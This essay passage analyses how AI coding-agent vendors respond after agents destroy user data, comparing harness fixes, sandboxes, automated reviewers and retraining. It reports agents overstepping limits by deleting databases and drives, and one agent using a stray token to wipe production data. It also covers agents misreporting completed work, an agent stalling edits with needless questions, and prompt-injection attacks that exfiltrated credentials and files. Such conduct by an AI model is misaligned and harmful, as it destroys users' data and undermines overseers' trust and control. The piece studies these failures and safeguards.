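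Automated reviewers have the same weakness even though they belong to the harness. Trębacz and colleagues write that they don't expect such systems to become "a source of deterministic guarantees", meaning that the same dangerous action might get different answers. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". It designed the reviewer never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's code to an outside site, but the reviewer still has to recognize them. A vendor can therefore make firmer promises about a sandbox or a separate database than about a reviewer.

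How much a broken promise costs a vendor depends on what it owes the customer. According to heise online, Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work on what he called a demo app. At an assumed $100 an hour, that time would be worth $10,000, and refunding his $607 in usage fees would cover about 6 percent of it. Unless a contract provides for more, the customer bears most of the loss.

### Side effects

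A reward meant to change one behavior can also change others. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward for that personality favored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined. Only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses used the personality, but they contained 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses without the personality, partly because OpenAI reused the model's output in later training.

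Training against destructive actions could similarly affect harmless edits, for example by making the agent ask needless questions before them. Jackson and colleagues report a related problem at Cursor. Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. This would have sharply reduced the number of edits it made, but Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

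Harness changes can also affect the model's work in unexpected ways. Anthropic spent several weeks testing its instruction to keep answers short and found no harm. After users complained, it ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic returned to the earlier behavior by deleting the instruction. OpenAI had no such simple option with GPT-5.5, because the habit was in the model's weights.

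Such mistakes also cost the vendor directly. After the three faults, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers, which gave them more use for the same price.

### Controls that interrupt and controls that don't

Approval prompts make users wait, and a planning-only mode delays the start of work. Automated reviewers and sandboxes that auto-approve commands reduce interruptions. Separate databases and checkpoints hardly affect users' work until something goes wrong.

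In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 internal actions, Auto-review cut interruptions from 720 to three. If each interruption takes 20 seconds, the total time falls from four hours to one minute. The real difference could be larger, because an agent that needs approval at midnight may wait until morning.

At $100 an hour, those four hours cost $400. If the average accident costs $5,000, the prompts pay for themselves only if they prevent at least one accident in every 125,000 actions. A developer working on a customer database might willingly pay that, but someone building a prototype probably wouldn't.

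Users can also switch the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users had used bypassPermissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues argue that friction harms security for this reason, as well as causing "large productivity costs". An added prompt can therefore make a product less safe as well as less pleasant if it drives enough people to a mode without checks.

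Vendors have reason to offer an automated reviewer because it can both catch dangerous commands and let the agent work for longer. Writing for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three proposed code changes by morning. He told Vorwerck that only auto mode made this kind of work possible.

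### Do users of auto mode produce more?

Anthropic says that among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before accepting). It cites this as evidence that fewer interruptions increase output, but it did not publish its method or a control group.

The people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive. Suppose heavy users of coding agents ship ten pull requests a week and light users ship five, whichever mode they use. If half of the people who choose auto mode are heavy users, that group averages 7.5. If one in five of the people who don't choose it is a heavy user, the others average 6. The auto mode group then ships 25 percent more, even though the mode has no effect.

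This kind of self-selection is likely because auto mode is most useful to people who run long tasks or several agents at once. Comparing the same people before and after they switched would remove some of the bias, but it could still mislead if people tend to switch when they start a large project. A better test would have been to switch a random half of customers to auto mode in August 2026 and the rest a month later, then compare the two groups during that month.

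Even a well-measured increase in pull requests might overstate the benefit, because an agent can divide the same work into more pieces, and a colleague has to spend time reviewing each one. The share of changes that teams accept and keep would be more informative. The drop in interruptions is easier to believe, because removing prompts reduces interruptions almost by definition.

### Pricing and revenue

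On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the tokens that the reviewer uses. It planned to do the same for Enterprise and cloud customers the following month. The reviewer adds a small number of tokens to each action it checks, so the mode with a reviewer had cost slightly more to use than bypassPermissions, which has none. After the change, Anthropic paid for the reviews, and these subscribers no longer paid more for choosing the safer mode.

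How much Anthropic earns in return depends on how the customer pays. When an agent works through the night, Anthropic earns more if the customer pays by the token. If the customer subscribes to a fixed plan, the extra work only adds to Anthropic's computing costs until the customer reaches a usage limit or moves to a more expensive plan. Auto mode may still be profitable for Anthropic if it leads subscribers to stay or upgrade, but the pull request figure doesn't show that it does.

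Replit ties its income more directly to the agent's work. In its changelog of 4 July 2025, two weeks before Lemkin's accident, Replit (2025) introduced effort-based billing, which prices each request by how much work the agent does. Longer uninterrupted runs therefore bring in more money per request, though Replit has to pay its model suppliers from that money.

The change may also have affected recovery. Under the new billing, Replit created one checkpoint per run instead of several. If users relied on these same checkpoints to roll back, they had fewer points to return to after a long run.

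Revenue from retraining is harder to isolate because the new model may also write better code and work faster. Customers may welcome a lower rate of deletions, but nobody can tell from sales how much they paid for it. The launch itself is also valuable. Catasta says Replit got "an incredible marketing pop" when it released a new agent on the same day as one of Anthropic's models.

### What retention data can reveal

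In its October 2025 investigation of Codex, OpenAI looked for faults by studying whether customers kept using the product. Tibo reports that the team trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention to details such as the model, software version, operating system, hardware and subscription plan. Tests had shown slightly worse performance on some older hardware. The retention analysis gave this finding some support, and OpenAI removed the hardware.

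This method suits faults that make the product slightly worse for many people. Suppose slow hardware affects 20 percent of users and 1 percent of them leave. Retention falls by 0.2 percentage points. If a deletion affects one user in 10,000 and all of those users leave, retention falls by only 0.01 points, although each of them suffers far more. A vendor that ranked faults by lost customers would rank the slow hardware above the deletion.

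OpenAI learned from individual reports, not from the retention models, that Codex had deleted and recreated files. Its main product metrics hadn't given an early warning of the wider decline either. During the investigation, OpenAI improved the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact conversation and hardware, and it was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. For rare data loss, a good reporting system is probably more useful than a retention model.

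### What business customers request

The person who buys a coding agent for a company often isn't the person who sees its permission prompts. At Nuro, engineers disliked approving commands, but the company thought letting them skip permissions was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. One engineer started building a system in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90 percent of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. He dropped it when Anthropic released auto mode. Nuro's engineers still use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletions.

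Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and centrally set auto mode as the default. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, told Vorwerck that letting everyone build their own workflows without telemetry (automatic records of how people use the tool) would be "very dangerous". Standard workflows and those records made the company confident enough to allow more autonomy. Magnussen also configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

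Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, routes the agent's requests to connected tools through a central proxy that inspects them and limits what each tool can do. One of its cloud engineers turns off auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each command himself. He explained that he had to weigh the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so they can't show what business buyers want in general. But Anthropic delayed the new default for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review the change, which suggests that the requests are common.

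Replit has added similar controls for reasons beyond deletions. From May 2025, its enterprise customers could require private web addresses for applications under development. In April 2026 it added custom groups for organizations that manage employee accounts through SCIM, a standard for keeping them up to date across services. It also began offering the agent through Google Cloud's marketplace, where companies can buy outside software through their Google Cloud accounts.

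An extra approval prompt mostly annoys individual subscribers, but a company may find it worth paying for if it applies only to dangerous commands and records who approved them. A vendor can sell to both groups by removing routine prompts for developers and letting administrators restore some of them.

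## Whether commercial incentives explain the vendors' choices

Commercial incentives could explain why vendors so often repair the harness first. A vendor can lose customers when the press reports that its agent deleted data, and most harness repairs are quick to build and easy to announce. But an engineer with no commercial stake might also start with the harness, so the order of repairs is weak evidence of motive unless commercial and engineering reasons would lead to different choices in some cases.

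### The argument and its predictions

The incentive explanation has three premises. First, publicized data loss threatens sales, because customers may switch to a rival or stop giving agents access to valuable data. Second, a harness repair is cheap, often takes only days and gives the vendor something specific to announce. Third, retraining takes longer and customers can't easily see its effect, but it brings in revenue if the new model also completes more tasks. If all three hold, a vendor will repair the harness first and retrain when the fault also makes the agent worse at its work.

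The argument depends on the difference between a fault's cost to users and its cost to the vendor. Suppose two faults each cost users $500,000 a year. One makes the agent delete home folders, and the news coverage costs the vendor $300,000 in sales. The other makes the agent claim it tested code when it didn't. Few users trace the damage to the agent, so the vendor loses only $10,000. If repairing either fault costs $100,000, both repairs would save users more than that, but the vendor would recover its money only by repairing the fault that deletes folders.

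This leads to predictions about timing, retraining and default settings:

- Repairs should follow publicity, even if users reported the same harm earlier.
- Vendors should retrain models mainly to correct faults that also cause failed tasks, and leave faults that users rarely notice.
- Controls that don't disturb users should become defaults, while controls that interrupt them or break their tools should stay optional.

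### Three more accidents

On 27 November 2025, a developer asked the agent in Antigravity, Google's AI code editor, to clear a project's cache. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the D: drive without asking for confirmation. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that the developer was using Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without the user's input. Most of the lost files were backed up on another drive.

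The developer accepted part of the blame. In a post quoted in a report on the AI Incident Database, he also blamed Google for providing "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands". Google said it was investigating. Windows Central pointed out that Google had advertised the product as "built for user trust", even for hobbyists. A user on Google's developer forum later reported in *CRITICAL BUG* that Antigravity had wiped his C: drive on 21 July 2026, though nobody has confirmed this.

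In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had an outage that the Financial Times linked to Kiro, the company's coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary, the newspaper reported that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that the engineer didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon replied that misconfigured access controls, not AI, caused the outage, which affected a single cost-reporting service in one region. The company had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, among other safeguards. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

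The best-documented of the three accidents happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates it to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, says he was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in a staging environment. The agent ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production database and, as far as Crane could tell, the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage.

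Railway recovered the data and changed its own service within days. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that a volume deleted through the website could already be restored for 48 hours, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those requests and delayed the deletion of backups too. Crane says Railway had no tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab says it did, but admits that customers couldn't easily tell which kind to pick.

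This repair protects Railway's customers whatever agent they use, because it applies at the point where the deletion takes effect. But it covers only the deletion of a whole volume. If an agent connects to the database and empties its tables, the volume still exists, so Railway can't use the 48-hour delay to restore the data.

### Testing the predictions

The table includes these accidents and those from Replit, Gemini CLI and Codex. It lists only repairs that a vendor or a news report connected to the accident, except where noted.

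| Accident | Harness or service repair | Training repair |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Separate databases and other changes, announced 20 July | None; Replit didn't own the models |
| Gemini CLI, 21 July 2025 | None traced to the accident | None traced |
| Codex deleting files to edit them, autumn 2025 | Limits on risky edits, promised on 31 October for the next week | Promised the same day for future models |
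| Antigravity, 27 November 2025 | None traced; Google said it was investigating | None traced |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Peer review for production access and other safeguards, disclosed after the newspaper report | None announced |
| PocketOS, 24 April 2026 | Delayed deletion at Railway within days; none traced to Cursor | None linked; Anthropic reported fewer destructive actions in a new model on 28 May |
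| Codex with GPT-5.6, July 2026 | New developer message, safer modes and extra safeguards, announced in mid-July | Reported, but unconfirmed |

The timing of the repairs mostly fits the incentive explanation. Replit responded two days after Lemkin posted about his deleted database, and Railway and OpenAI also acted within days of public complaints. Earlier reports about Codex support the explanation most clearly. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reported that on 7 March 2026 the app, running GPT-5.4 in Full Access mode, had deleted files from his project, desktop and other folders. OpenAI announced its safeguards more than four months later, after similar complaints about GPT-5.6 had reached the press.

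That delay has other possible explanations. The March report is unverified, its cause may have been different, and OpenAI may have needed several similar cases to find the fault with `HOME`. Still, a program that checks whether a deletion targets someone's desktop would have been useful whatever the cause.

Commercial incentives explain Google's response to its two accidents less well. Both accidents received international coverage, and Google makes both the model and the harness, so it could have repaired either. Yet no repair can be traced to either accident. Incentives could still explain this if Google, given its size, had little revenue at risk in these products, but an explanation that accounts for both a quick public repair and the absence of one doesn't predict much.

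Amazon's motives are also unclear. The company says it introduced the safeguards because it learns from every incident, however small. If it did so before the newspaper report appeared, publicity can't have been the reason. Either way, Amazon had commercial reasons to prevent another interruption to a service it sells, and to blame access controls instead of the agent, which it also sells. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quotes the Financial Times as reporting that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Wider use makes access controls more important and a finding against the agent more awkward.

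The prediction about retraining is hard to test because most deletions also interfere with the user's task. The only training repair in the table that a vendor publicly promised was for Codex's tendency to delete a file in order to edit it, which could leave the file missing and the edit unfinished. A better test would be a fault that destroys data after the agent has done everything the user asked, as in Kudish's accident in July 2026, when the agent had finished his task before it began the clean-up. OpenAI had already called such overreach a major focus of its research. This counts only slightly against the prediction, because researching a fault doesn't mean it has been repaired.

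### Why announcements undercount retraining

The right-hand column of the table is probably missing some repairs. A vendor can announce a new permission check on the day it's released and name the accident that prompted it. But a change in training usually reaches users months later, in a model with hundreds of other changes, and the vendor may describe it without mentioning any accident.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published 34 days after the PocketOS deletion, reports that reckless and destructive actions were "substantially reduced" compared with Opus 4.7. It doesn't connect the improvement to PocketOS, and much of the work may predate the deletion.

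Anthropic had tested for this kind of behavior in Opus 4.7 as well, a model it released eight days before the PocketOS accident. In the test, the model is partway through a task under time pressure, can't ask a person for guidance and faces a problem that is hard to solve without side effects. Another model simulates the results of its commands, so nothing real is at risk. The tested model fails if it takes a destructive step or gives up before looking for a safe alternative. PocketOS's agent failed in much the same way, by using a destructive command to get past an obstacle.

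The table shows fairly well which repairs vendors announce first, but it is poor evidence of whether they retrain. The column would look much the same if model developers had retrained after every accident in the table but publicly linked only one in seven of those changes to an accident.

### What a disinterested engineer would do

A rival explanation is that hard limits are the right place to start, because the operating system can block a destructive command, while training can only make one less likely.

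In its account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic recommends limiting what the agent can reach first and shaping the model's behavior second, because protection in the model "can't stand alone". In one outside test of resistance to hidden instructions, about 0.1 percent of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, but 5 or 6 percent did when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt each time.

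An exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026 shows why better training may not help at all in some cases. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A model trained to follow its user's wishes has little reason to refuse, since the user typed the request, and Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same. A limit on outgoing connections would have blocked the transfer regardless of who asked for it.

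Hard limits can fail too. In another case, an attacker's hidden instructions made Claude Cowork upload a user's files to the attacker's account at Anthropic. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's own address was on the approved list. Anthropic had written that filter itself, and the attack did not breach the established isolation software. An engineer who learned from this case would still start with hard limits, but would prefer mature components and keep improving the model.

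Anthropic has a commercial interest in its recommendation. It opens the same article by arguing that the downside of not deploying agents is growing, and limits on what an agent can reach make wider deployment easier to defend. But Crane, who lost a database and had good reason to want a better model, came to a similar conclusion. He called system prompts "advisory, not enforcing" and wanted the companies that receive an agent's requests to enforce the limits. Because an angry customer recommended the same order of repairs, Anthropic's commercial interests aren't needed to explain its recommendation.

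The order of repairs is therefore only very weak evidence for one explanation over the other. If a harness repair is 90 percent likely to come first under incentives and 85 percent likely under engineering judgment, five cases in which it does come first multiply the odds in favor of incentives by (0.90 ÷ 0.85)^5, or about 1.3. A single choice that is 60 percent likely under incentives but only 20 percent likely under engineering judgment would triple the odds. A few choices that are much more likely under one explanation than the other are thus better evidence than a long list of accidents after which the harness was repaired first.

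### Where the explanations diverge

By Anthropic's reasoning, a hard boundary such as a sandbox should come first, and an automated reviewer should add to it. Anthropic describes auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, as a layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". Yet in August 2026 it made auto mode the default and left the sandbox off, so new users get the reviewer without the boundary. Commercial incentives could explain this choice, because a sandbox can break tools in a customer's first session, whereas the reviewer rarely interrupts anyone.

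Anthropic also has engineering reasons for leaving the sandbox off by default, such as its problems with native Windows commands and database clients. It says that auto mode is meant for situations where boundaries like the sandbox aren't available. But these problems justify exceptions for some users better than they justify leaving the sandbox off for everyone. OpenAI sells to many of the same developers and keeps the Codex sandbox on, so the market doesn't force a vendor to make it optional.

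Full-access modes are another point of disagreement. Some users have legitimate reasons to need them, and Anthropic publishes a container in which Claude Code can run unattended. An engineer concerned only with safety could let the agent skip all checks inside that container and make the mode much harder to use elsewhere. Anthropic instead recommends isolation and leaves the decision to the user. OpenAI closed an accidental route into Full Access after the July deletions but kept the mode. These choices could reflect a desire to keep impatient developers as customers or a belief that users should control their own computers.

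Neither explanation accounts well for missing checks on obviously catastrophic commands. A warning before an agent erases an entire drive would interrupt almost nobody and could spare the vendor bad publicity. Claude Code has such a check even in its full-access mode. If the Antigravity report is accurate, Google's product had no effective equivalent in Turbo mode. Haste is a plausible reason for the omission. Crane complains that the industry connects agents to live systems faster than it builds the safety measures they need. Competition to release products early is a commercial pressure, but it affects what vendors leave out at launch more than how they choose repairs afterwards.

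The vendors' work on false progress reports is the hardest to explain by commercial incentives. If an agent hides a flaw in its code, the user may not notice for months and may never blame the agent, so the vendor should have little commercial reason to retrain the model. But Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flawed code unreported, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work less often.

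Commercial motives could still play a part. Business customers review code and eventually discover some of these failures, and a reputation for honest reports helps sell an agent that works unsupervised. Outsiders don't know how much each company spent on this work, so they can't tell whether the failures received as much attention as their harm to users warranted. The work does rule out the simplest incentive explanation, that vendors retrain only for faults customers complain about.

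Engineering judgment is enough to explain why vendors usually repair the harness first. Commercial incentives do more to explain which protections vendors leave optional and how easily users can switch off the rest.

### The tendency that remains in the model

Whatever the vendor's motive, a harness repair leaves the model as likely as before to propose a destructive action, so the fault can return wherever someone uses the model without the repaired harness. Claude Code's check on dangerous deletions could not have protected PocketOS, because Crane was using Claude through Cursor. In July 2026, OpenAI models running without the company's usual product safeguards broke into another company's systems during an internal evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the production harness and system prompt can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure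 more than a hundredfold.

A small amount of unprotected use can account for most of the damage. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 destructive actions in a year, 950 of them in a product that blocks 99 percent and 50 in places with no checks. About ten get through in the product and all 50 get through elsewhere, so 5 percent of the attempts cause more than 80 percent of the accidents. Improving the product's check to 99.9 percent would prevent about nine accidents, while retraining that halved attempts everywhere would prevent about 30.

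The usual reply is that safer products give vendors time to train models and the data to do it. OpenAI planned its October 2025 repairs to Codex this way. Blocked actions are useful examples because they show what the model tries to do in real work without anyone losing data. In OpenAI's internal snapshot, the automated reviewer denied seven of 10,000 actions. At that rate, a million actions would produce about 700 denials for researchers to study.

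Those examples include only the actions that the reviewer caught, so a model trained on them would learn most about the mistakes that the harness already stops. Someone would also have to remove the wrongly blocked actions, or the model would learn to avoid harmless commands. A vendor needs user reports and tests with known answers to find the destructive actions that the reviewer missed.

A tighter harness gives the vendor time to retrain the model, but this helps only if the vendor uses that time, and a harness that prevents most complaints also removes some of the commercial pressure to retrain. OpenAI did try to move some of the protection into the model with GPT-5.6, but it was revising the developer message again within about a week of publishing the test results.
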